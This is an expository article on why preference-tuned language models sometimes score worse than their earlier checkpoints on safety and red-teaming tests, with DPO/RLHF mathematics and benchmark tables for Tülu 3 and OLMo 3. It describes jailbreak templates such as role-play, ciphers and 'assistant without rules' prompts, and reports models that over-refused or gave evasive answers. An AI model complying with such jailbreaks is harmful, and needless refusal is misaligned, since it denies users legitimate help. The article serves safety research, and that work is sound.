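# Preference-tuned language models that score below their starting models on safety tests, and multi-objective training as a remedy

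## Preference tuning, red-teaming sets and the models being compared

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from pairs of answers, one labelled better than the other. Developers use it to make models more helpful and less likely to assist with harmful requests. Tuned models are usually safer than models that have only been pretrained, but some give harmful answers more often than the models they were tuned from.

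How serious a drop in safety score is depends on which earlier model the tuned model is compared with. Chatbots are trained in several stages, and developers often save a copy, or checkpoint, after each one. A tuned model can be less safe than one checkpoint and still much safer than another.

### The training stages

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the formulas below all use this quantity.

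In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow or decline instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on prompts paired with example answers, raising the probability of each example answer. The fine-tuned model, called the supervised checkpoint, is usually the starting point for preference tuning. Some developers add a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where the model receives a reward only if its answer is correct.

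In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built one such sequence on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and released every checkpoint. The 8-billion-parameter version has the following sequence.

| Stage | Training material | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example answers | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO |
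| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with checkable answers | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B |

Safety training can begin before the preference stage. About 111,000 of the 939,000 supervised prompts in Tülu 3 come from datasets on safety and on requests the model should turn down, so preference tuning starts from a model already trained on many refusals. Other projects skip the supervised stage. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early Anthropic models that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning with only a light step in between, which the paper compares to prompting.

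### From preference pairs to a training loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard mathematics and then a shortcut. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$. Under this model, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$, the preferred answer, to $y_l$, the rejected one, is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward 2 higher for $y_w$ gives about 88%.

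A reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, estimates those hidden rewards. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of labelled pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. Only the difference between two rewards enters. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so the scale has no fixed point at which an answer becomes acceptable. If both answers in a pair are harmful, the less bad one still counts as preferred.

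Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model itself. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\big\{R(\theta)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the supervised checkpoint. The first term, $R(\theta)$, is the average of $r_\phi(x,y)$ over the dataset's prompts and the model's own answers to them. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any in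 the labelled data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Developers commonly maximise this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the model.

The shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the objective above has a known form: it takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

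$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

with $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. Nobody can practically compute $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers, but it depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss removes the separate reward model. With the shorthand $\rho_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for an answer's log-ratio, what remains is

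$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big\{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big\}\Big)\Big].$$

Each log-ratio compares an answer's current probability with its probability under the reference model, and the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log-ratios. If training moves the preferred answer's log-ratio to +1 and the rejected answer's to −1, the gap is 2. Log-ratios of −3 and −5 give the same gap and so the same loss, even though the preferred answer is then about a twentieth as likely as it was at the start. Researchers call such a fall likelihood displacement. The loss does not determine which other answers gain the lost probability.

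None of these formulas contains a term for safety. "Better" means whatever the labelling procedure rewards. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues collected answers from several models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harmlessness. They used the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer as the rejected one.

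### Red-teaming sets and unsafe rates

A red-teaming set is a collection of prompts that people or other models have written to draw harmful answers from a model. Some prompts ask directly for something harmful, such as malware or a racist joke. Others are adversarial and use a role-play, a false justification or a cipher to get around the model's refusals.

To score a model, researchers collect its answers and pass them to a judge, nowadays usually another language model. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, define the unsafe rate as

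$$\hat U=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}h(x_i,y_{ik}),$$

for $n$ harmful prompts with $K$ sampled answers each. The judge's verdict $h$ is 1 if answer $y_{ik}$ gives substantive help with harmful request $x_i$, and 0 otherwise. With 440 prompts, one answer apiece and 22 harmful answers, the rate is 5%. Papers on attacks report much the same quantity as an attack success rate. Lambert and colleagues, and the developers' report *Olmo 3* (2025), turn the scale round so that a higher score is safer.

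The rate depends on the test set-up as well as the model. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the permitted length of the answer could change attack success rates by up to 30% under the word-matching judges of earlier work, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens. The choice of judge also affects the rate. On one set of prompts, Latif and colleagues report 12.3% for a small Qwen model under a general-purpose judge and 28.2% under the judge supplied by the test's makers. Missing answers can also distort the comparison. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, reached a final answer on only 63.8% of one test's prompts. Its unsafe rate was 18.3% of the answers it gave, but would drop to 11.7% if missing answers counted as refusals. Two checkpoints are comparable only when the prompts, judge and answer settings are the same.

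Four harmful-request tests and one test of needless refusal recur in this literature:

- HarmBench contains 510 behaviours that its authors chose as breaches of law or widely held norms, from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violation, 400 of them in text and 110 with images.
- WildGuardTest has 1,725 items, 55% of them plain and 45% adversarial, and comes from *WildGuard* (2024), which also supplies a widely used judge model that labels harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals.
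- SORRY-Bench, in its 2025 release, has 440 basic requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and can restate them in 20 styles, including slang, appeals to authority, ciphers and translations.
- AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and specialised advice, and has a public set of 1,200 prompts.
- XSTest pairs 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that superficially resemble them, for instance through a word with a second, harmless meaning.

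XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. This needs its own measurement because a model that refused everything would have a perfect unsafe rate of zero and be useless. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, applied DPO to supervised checkpoints from eight model families, using preference data with a safety focus. Averaged over the models, harmful answers became rarer, but refusals of benign prompts became more common. A safety score can also combine both measures. The six-test average in Tülu 3 includes XSTest and a set of harmless but adversarially worded prompts, so a model can raise its score by answering harmless requests as well as by refusing harmful ones.

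### Two preference datasets

Much of the experimental work uses HH-RLHF, the "helpful and harmless" data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and saw two answers at each turn. Those on the helpfulness task asked for ordinary assistance and chose the more helpful and honest answer. Those on the red-teaming task tried to provoke toxic language or get help with harmful goals, such as planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* answer. Training then treats the less harmful answer in each red-teaming pair as the preferred one.

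Red-teaming conversations get steadily worse under this procedure, because the crowdworker keeps selecting the worse answer. Bai and colleagues did this deliberately, to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, and warned that such data is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran an automatic toxicity detector over the part of the dataset they trained on, about 100,000 pairs, and it rated 5.7% of the preferred answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic.

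PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, records which of two answers is preferred and also labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Researchers can therefore find pairs in which the preferred answer or both answers are harmful. SafeDPO, one of the methods that Cherednichenko and Klypa applied to this dataset, reverses the preference when only the preferred answer is unsafe and discards the pair when both answers are unsafe.

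### Worse than which model?

The broadest claim is that a tuned model gives more harmful answers than the pretrained model. This is the hardest claim to support on red-teaming sets. Latif and colleagues tested the OLMo 3 models, whose developers also publish the model from every training stage, and found that preference tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers above the supervised checkpoint's but left it far below the pretrained model's.

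Li and colleagues did find losses against pretrained models, though none of their tests was a red-teaming set. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning and then PPO or DPO on HH-RLHF. The models' agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%, and their accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by a quarter on average. They became better at recognising immoral acts, and their toxicity barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the losses on bias and truthfulness, so anyone comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have wrongly blamed preference tuning. The models also leaked more private information, and most of that increase did come from preference tuning.

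A narrower claim is that the tuned model is less safe than the supervised checkpoint it started from. This comparison isolates the effect of the preference stage, and the released models provide the clearest evidence here. Tülu 3's safety average gets worse between the two stages, as does OLMo 3's in Latif and colleagues' tests. But the result depends on how safe the supervised checkpoint was. Cherednichenko and Klypa's checkpoints had been trained on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and DPO on safety-labelled pairs made them safer. Tülu 3's checkpoint had been trained on many safety examples, so its safety had more room to decline.

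Tuning can also start from a finished chat model that has already had safety training. Lambert and colleagues' comparisons include a possible example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B, which started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Nemotron's safety average is 69.0, compared with 76.5 for the Instruct model (higher is safer). It did better on HarmBench, XSTest and WildGuardTest but worse on three sets that consist largely of jailbreaks. On one of these, built from well-known jailbreak templates, the score fell from 80.0 to 36.3. Lambert and colleagues describe Nemotron only as fine-tuned from another post-trained model, which doesn't establish whether preference data caused the drop.

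Bai and colleagues observed that models tuned purely for helpfulness are "far easier to red-team" than models tuned on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. This is evidence about the choice of preference data, but it doesn't show whether the helpful-only models had become more harmful than the model they started from.

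## Safety scores at each training stage of openly documented models

Few developers release a checkpoint from every stage of training. When they do, anyone can run the same safety tests on each checkpoint and see where the score changed. The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints from every stage for two model families, Tülu 3 (2024) and OLMo 3 (2025). In both, the preference-tuned checkpoint did worse on most safety tests than the supervised checkpoint before it.

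### Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues ran six safety tests on the supervised checkpoint (SFT), the preference-tuned checkpoint (DPO) and the final model. Higher scores are safer.

| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
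| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

The last three tests consist largely of jailbreaks. JailbreakTrigger has 400 prompts based on 13 attack methods. WildJailbreakTest has 2,000 harmful requests in adversarial wording and 210 harmless ones. Do-Anything-Now puts harmful requests from HarmBench inside well-known jailbreak templates, typically instructions to play an assistant without rules.

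Do-Anything-Now reuses HarmBench's requests but disguises them with templates. The 8B supervised checkpoint failed about 5 of the 321 prompts in this version of HarmBench, the preference-tuned checkpoint 18 and the final model 17. On the 300 Do-Anything-Now prompts, failures rose from 35 to 91 to 114. The tuned model still refused nearly all of the plainly worded requests, but it complied with disguised ones far more often than the supervised checkpoint did. Do-Anything-Now accounts for more than half of the fall in the 8B model's average safety score at the preference stage.

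By contrast, the 8B model improved on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts. Its errors fell from about 43 in 450 to 30. The published score doesn't separate harmful answers from needless refusals, but the model was refusing less on almost every other test, so preference tuning probably improved the score by reducing needless refusals.

The 70B model shows nearly the same pattern. Its average fell by 5.4 points at the preference stage, compared with 5.9 for the 8B model, and a lower Do-Anything-Now score accounts for about three-quarters of the 70B model's drop. Its HarmBench score fell by only one point. For the 405B model, Lambert and colleagues report only averages: 87.7 for the supervised checkpoint, 85.5 after preference tuning and 86.7 for the final model. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, slightly lowered the average in the two smaller models and raised it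 in the largest.

The models had unusually high safety scores before these losses. The 8B checkpoint averaged 93.1 on safety after supervised fine-tuning, but 74.7 when Lambert and colleagues left out the safety examples. Preference tuning lowered the average from 93.1 to 87.2, removing about a third of the gain from those examples. The preference-tuned model still scored well above Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which averaged 75.2.

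How the developers chose their preference data helps to explain why they accepted the loss. They looked for the mixture with the best average over their development tests, while also checking particular target skills. Safety was one of twelve scores in that average, so its fall of 5.9 points lowered the average by only about half a point. Over the same stage, the 8B model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 42.0, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, rose from 12.4% to 33.5%. The overall average rose by about four points.

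The preference labels are a more plausible cause of the decline than a shortage of safety prompts. GPT-4o did not rate the answers for harmlessness, so a detailed answer to a harmful request could outscore a refusal. About 64,000 of the 425,000 prompts in the preference-tuning pool came from the safety and non-compliance collections, a slightly larger share than in supervised fine-tuning, although no single model used the whole pool.

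The average safety score was high after supervised fine-tuning and lower after preference tuning, but the stage scores cannot show what caused the drop. The prompts, answers, labels and loss function all changed between those two checkpoints, and any of them could be responsible. Narrowing down the cause requires experiments that start from the same checkpoint and change fewer things at a time.

### The same prompts with different answers

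Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, came close to doing this, although safety was not their main subject. They tested whether a model can improve by learning from answers no better than its own if the preferred answer in each pair is better than the rejected one. They kept Tülu 3's 8B supervised checkpoint and preference prompts but replaced the answers. A small model wrote every preferred answer, and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. They treated the larger model's answer as the better one without having a judge rate either.

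They then ran the same six safety tests and averaged the scores in two groups. The refusal average covers XSTest, HarmBench and WildGuardTest, and the jailbreak average covers the other three. The table also gives each model's average on eleven tests of general ability. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Preference data | General ability | Refusal | Jailbreak | All safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
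| None (supervised checkpoint) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |

All four preference datasets lowered the safety average. The refusal scores barely moved, and almost all of the loss came from the jailbreak tests, as it had in Tülu 3's own record. Geng and colleagues also retested the two released Tülu 3 checkpoints, which gives a rough check on measurement error. They got averages of 93.2 and 87.3, within 0.1 of the developers' figures, and no individual test differed by more than one point.

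GPT-4o's ratings can't fully explain the drop in safety, because safety also fell with the three datasets that didn't use them. Geng and colleagues conjecture that the cause is the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share. If a prompt doesn't bring out a difference in safety between two answers, a model can't learn about safety from the pair. They also suggest that the worst result may have come from preferring Qwen 3B's answers, which could have made the tuned model less safe because Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with a jailbreak average of 57.6 compared with 71.1.

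That second explanation doesn't extend to the Llama pair. Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 versus 74.4), yet a model trained to prefer Llama 3B's answers lost eight points of jailbreak resistance. This fits the conjecture about prompts, since the two models' difference in safety may not have appeared in their answers to the Tülu 3 prompts. But Geng and colleagues report no safety scores for models tuned on other prompts, so the conjecture remains untested.

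Across the four datasets, the more general ability a model gained, the more safety it lost. Another explanation, then, may be that any tuning that makes this checkpoint markedly more capable and willing to answer also weakens its refusals, whatever the prompts. Four models are too few to choose between the explanations, and they also share a starting checkpoint and a training method. Experiments designed to isolate the preference step are better suited to testing them.

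### The OLMo 3 audit

OLMo 3 offers a test on a different pretrained model. Its 7-billion-parameter version splits into three branches after pretraining. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. Both branches went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The third branch, RL-Zero, went through only reinforcement learning.

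*Olmo 3* describes both DPO datasets as building on delta learning, the approach Geng and colleagues used in the previous experiment. For the Instruct branch, the developers added multi-turn conversations and adjusted answer lengths to encourage brevity.

In November 2026 Latif and colleagues published an audit of twelve OLMo 3 7B checkpoints. They gave each model one attempt at every prompt and had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the final answer was unsafe. They also ran SORRY-Bench's own judge, a small model that decides whether an answer fulfils the harmful request. Lower rates are safer. Brackets show 95% intervals, calculated with the audit's formula for its 436 SORRY-Bench prompts.

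| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, Claude judge | AILuminate, Claude judge | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% (34.5–43.6) | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct-SFT | 3.0% (1.8–5.0) | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct-DPO | 5.3% (3.5–7.8) | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct-RL | 3.9% (2.4–6.2) | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think-SFT | 8.9% (6.6–12.0) | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think-DPO | 12.2% (9.4–15.6) | 18.2% | 46.3% |
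| Think-RL | 7.6% (5.4–10.4) | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| RL-Zero General | 55.7% (51.0–60.3) | 59.3% | 89.0% |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, on both prompt sets and under both judges, but every Instruct and Think checkpoint was still far safer than the pretrained model. Even the worst of them, Think-DPO, had less than a third of the pretrained model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench under the Claude judge.

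The SORRY-Bench increase is weak evidence on its own. In the Instruct branch, unsafe answers rose from 13 to 23, and the two intervals overlap. A second run of the Instruct-SFT checkpoint at the same settings gave 3.9% unsafe answers instead of 3.0%, and only 63% of its answers were identical to those in the first run, although the model was supposed to pick its most likely token every time. Instruct-RL also scored 3.9%, so the audit provides little evidence that the final Instruct model is less safe than the supervised checkpoint on this test.

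AILuminate, with 1,200 prompts, gives stronger evidence of the increase. For the Instruct branch, the same formula gives intervals of roughly 4–6% before DPO and 7–11% after it. For the Think branch, the two intervals nearly meet at about 16% but don't overlap. Latif and colleagues also tested the Instruct-SFT checkpoint at higher sampling temperatures. Its AILuminate rate never exceeded 6.4% at temperatures up to 1.0, a common setting, compared with 8.9% for Instruct-DPO. Comparing the SFT and DPO answers prompt by prompt would be more sensitive than comparing intervals, but the audit does this only for the final Think and Instruct models.

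Reinforcement learning had a less consistent effect. It made the Think model safer on all three measures. For the Instruct model, the SORRY-Bench rate fell under both judges and the AILuminate rate rose from 8.9% to 9.8%, but none of these changes is large enough to rule out chance.

Neither the audit nor the Tülu 3 record can show why the rates changed, because each stage brought new data as well as a new objective, and the Think and Instruct branches differ in both. Latif and colleagues make this point when they compare the two branches. The audit does add a second pretrained model and a second set of tests on which safety fell at the same stage.

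### Why a developer's tests could disagree with the audit

*Olmo 3*, the developers' own paper, reports gains at each stage of the Think model's post-training. This doesn't directly contradict the audit, because the claim is about performance in general, and the headline comparison for the larger Think model covers mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction-following, knowledge and chat but includes no safety score. The published set-ups show how scores on a safety test such as HarmBench could improve at the DPO stage while those on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate got worse.

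The two judges measure different things. The Allen Institute released Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 with the same evaluation toolkit, and its Tülu 3 safety tests use the WildGuard judge to classify whether the model refused. The audit's judge classifies whether the answer gave substantive harmful help. If a model responds to a request for malware with general advice on computer security, the first judge may count a failure because the model didn't clearly refuse, but the second should count the answer as safe. If preference tuning replaced many such answers with plain refusals, the HarmBench score would rise and the audit's unsafe rate would not change. Any new harmful answers elsewhere would then raise the audit's rate.

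The tests also use different prompts. Many of HarmBench's concern serious crimes, while some of SORRY-Bench's are much milder, such as a request for words to irritate an unemployed spouse. If a model became stricter about weapons but more willing to fulfill mild requests like that one, its scores on the two tests could move in opposite directions even if both were accurate.

Limits on output length matter most for the Think models. Latif and colleagues allowed reasoning models 12,000 tokens and judged the final answer separately from the reasoning, while Lambert and colleagues limited generated answers to 4,096 tokens in the Tülu 3 tests. A Think model might still be reasoning when it reaches the shorter limit, and its score would then depend on how the judge treated a response with no answer. If DPO also changed how long the model reasoned, the score could change even if the model would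 comply with the same requests as before.

These differences could explain a conflict, but confirming that any of them does would require running both judges on the same saved answers. The Tülu 3 results show how much the choice of prompts matters. For the 70B model, the WildGuardTest score rose by 0.1 points at the preference stage while the Do-Anything-Now score fell by 24.7, with the same judge scoring both tests.

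### A checkpoint that scored below the pretrained model

RL-Zero General is the only one of the twelve checkpoints that did worse than the pretrained model on both of the audit's prompt sets. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, without example answers or a DPO stage. They made the RL-Zero models to let researchers study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning. They trained separate versions on mathematics, code, precise instruction-following and a general mix of tasks, and a fifth on a combination of domains.

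Across the five versions, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for instruction-following to 55.7% for General, with the combined version at 20.2%, code at 25.7% and mathematics at 35.1%. The mathematics version was also slightly worse than the pretrained model on AILuminate, at 39.2% compared with 35.4%. The choice of training tasks evidently made a large difference, though the audit doesn't establish which feature of the tasks was responsible.

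The result for General shows that further training can leave a model with a higher measured unsafe rate than it had after pretraining, but it is therefore not an example of DPO having that effect. Part of the gap may come from the test, because the auditors gave the pretrained model plain text to continue and the RL-Zero models a chat format, and the format affects whether a model answers the request at all.

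The ranking also depends on the judge. SORRY-Bench's own judge, like Claude Haiku, rates General worse than the pretrained model, at 89.0% compared with 55.4%. But in a separate comparison of three judges, for which Latif and colleagues used a different procedure, only Haiku rated General worse, at 67% unsafe compared with 50% for the pretrained model. An OpenAI GPT model rated General 31% unsafe and the pretrained model 33%, and Anthropic's larger Claude Opus rated them 21% and 28%. Opus declined to grade some answers on sensitive subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, and the auditors left those answers out of its rates.

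## Training experiments that isolate the effect of preference data

Safety scores fall at the preference stage in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, but comparing their checkpoints can't show why, because the training data and the loss function changed together. A training experiment can start several runs from the same model and change only the preference data or the order of the stages. Researchers have run such experiments since 2022, on models with 350 million to 52 billion parameters. Training on preference pairs chosen for safety generally made models safer than their starting models, while helpfulness training could undo part of an earlier safety gain. In one small experiment, a DPO-trained model scored three answers lower on safety than its pretrained version.

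### Helpfulness data with and without harmlessness data

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran some of the earliest experiments of this kind. They had collected helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons separately, so they could train some models on the helpfulness comparisons alone and others on both. The models trained on both were much less harmful and still very helpful.

Harmlessness data also caused a problem. Early in the project, many models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. To find the cause, Bai and colleagues tracked the reward scores of a 52-billion-parameter model during training. Its answers to red-teaming prompts scored near the top of the range found in the harmlessness data, while its answers to helpfulness prompts got ordinary scores. They concluded that training had gone too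 far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness.

They gave two reasons. Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, because a model only has to recognise a harmful request and give a reply such as "I can't answer that", which probably scores well on any such request. The labelling procedure made this worse because crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful answer, so the later turns of a conversation gave the model no examples of a good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the harm and tries to dissuade the user. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

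In *Constitutional AI*, a second Anthropic team (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) ran RLHF directly on pretrained models, once with helpfulness data alone and once with both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Crowdworkers compared answers from snapshots taken during training, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Both models' harmlessness ratings fell later in training. The researchers thought that the helpful-only model had become more willing to assist with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax, and suspected that the other model had become more evasive.

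Crowdworkers in the first study chose the less harmful answer, but those in the second were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were about equally harmless. Evasiveness counted against a model only because of this change, which probably also explains why the helpful-only model trailed the other model by much less than in the first study. The late fall in ratings is relative to earlier snapshots from the same run, so it doesn't show that either model ended up more harmful than the pretrained model.

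Human red-teamers did attack an untuned model in a third Anthropic study. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared four types of model, each with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters:

- The plain model saw one example conversation, so that it would behave as a chat partner, and had no safety measures.
- The prompted model saw 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
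- The rejection-sampled model wrote 16 answers with the prompted model, and a preference model picked out the two least harmful.
- The RLHF model started from the prompted model and learned to maximise the preference model's score.

The red team of 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks without knowing which model they were attacking. After each conversation, they rated their success from 0 to 4. Larger RLHF models were significantly harder to red-team, but size made little difference for the other three types. The rejection sampling model was the most resistant at every size, though often because it gave evasive answers. Prompting did not make the plain model significantly more resistant, although the same research group had found that it did with fixed test prompts.

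These findings rely on harmlessness scores from a preference model. Such scores also guided the RLHF and rejection-sampled models, so the comparison may overstate how harmless both are. The red team was also narrower than its size suggests, since about 50 people made some 80% of the attacks. Even so, the study gives no sign that RLHF on mixed data makes a large model easier to red-team than a plain one. It did not test a model trained only on helpfulness data, so it cannot show whether such data alone would have that effect.

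### Which stage caused the losses

Li and colleagues tested their models between the stages of training on HH-RLHF as well as at the end, whereas Ganguli and colleagues measured safety only in finished models. The four models were Llama-7B and three openly released Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The supervised stage used only the preferred answers, and PPO and DPO each started from the resulting checkpoint. The overall changes below are averages across the four models, and any single figure given for both algorithms is a relative change.

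| Property | Test | Change from the pretrained model | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Complete about 1,200 sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations | Negligible | Small rise in SFT, then a small fall in PPO or DPO |
| Stereotyping | Agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement up 150% | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Recognise 983 immoral acts as wrong | Missed cases down from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
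| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Keep a secret that the user has just shared, over 1,800 prompts | Leakage up 12% | PPO or DPO |

The toxicity test comes closest to red-teaming, but the model's task is to continue a sentence, and a polite continuation could still explain how to build a weapon.

The two stages need separate measurements because they can affect toxicity differently. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. Preference tuning also pushes the model away from the rejected answers, which are more toxic on average. On this account, preference tuning partly reversed the increase in toxicity caused by supervised fine-tuning.

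Privacy, by contrast, got worse. Li and colleagues suggest that comparisons about helpfulness made the models more willing to follow a user's latest request, even when the user had earlier asked for secrecy. They explain stereotyping similarly, suggesting that helpfulness data rewards agreement with the user. If so, the same willingness could also weaken refusals of harmful requests, but they didn't test this.

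### Tracing losses to training examples

Comparing stages identifies the dataset involved but not the examples within it. To find those, Li and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z).$$

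Here $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters $\theta$ raises the loss fastest. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. When the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$, and the influence is negative. Nobody can compute $H^{-1}$ exactly for a model with billions of parameters, so Li and colleagues approximated it.

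They adapted the method to each stage, using the stage's own loss for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. PPO has no comparable loss for a single preference pair, so they traced influence on the reward model instead. Each test example paired the model's answers from before and after the stage. They reversed the sign of the influence scores and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, so that a positive score marks a training example that pushed the model in the direction it moved.

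A high average score means that many training examples contributed to a change, while a low one usually means that a few examples caused most of it. Li and colleagues also identified examples that a person would expect to do harm, and the scores mostly matched that expectation. They proposed removing such examples but did not retrain a model without them. The scores therefore remain estimates, and the theory behind them assumes a much simpler loss surface than a large neural network has.

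Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, did retrain. They dropped the curvature term, compared gradients directly and used only the last four blocks of the network's layers. These changes let them process all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's supervised dataset in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They ranked the examples by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, removed the top 20% and trained on the rest.

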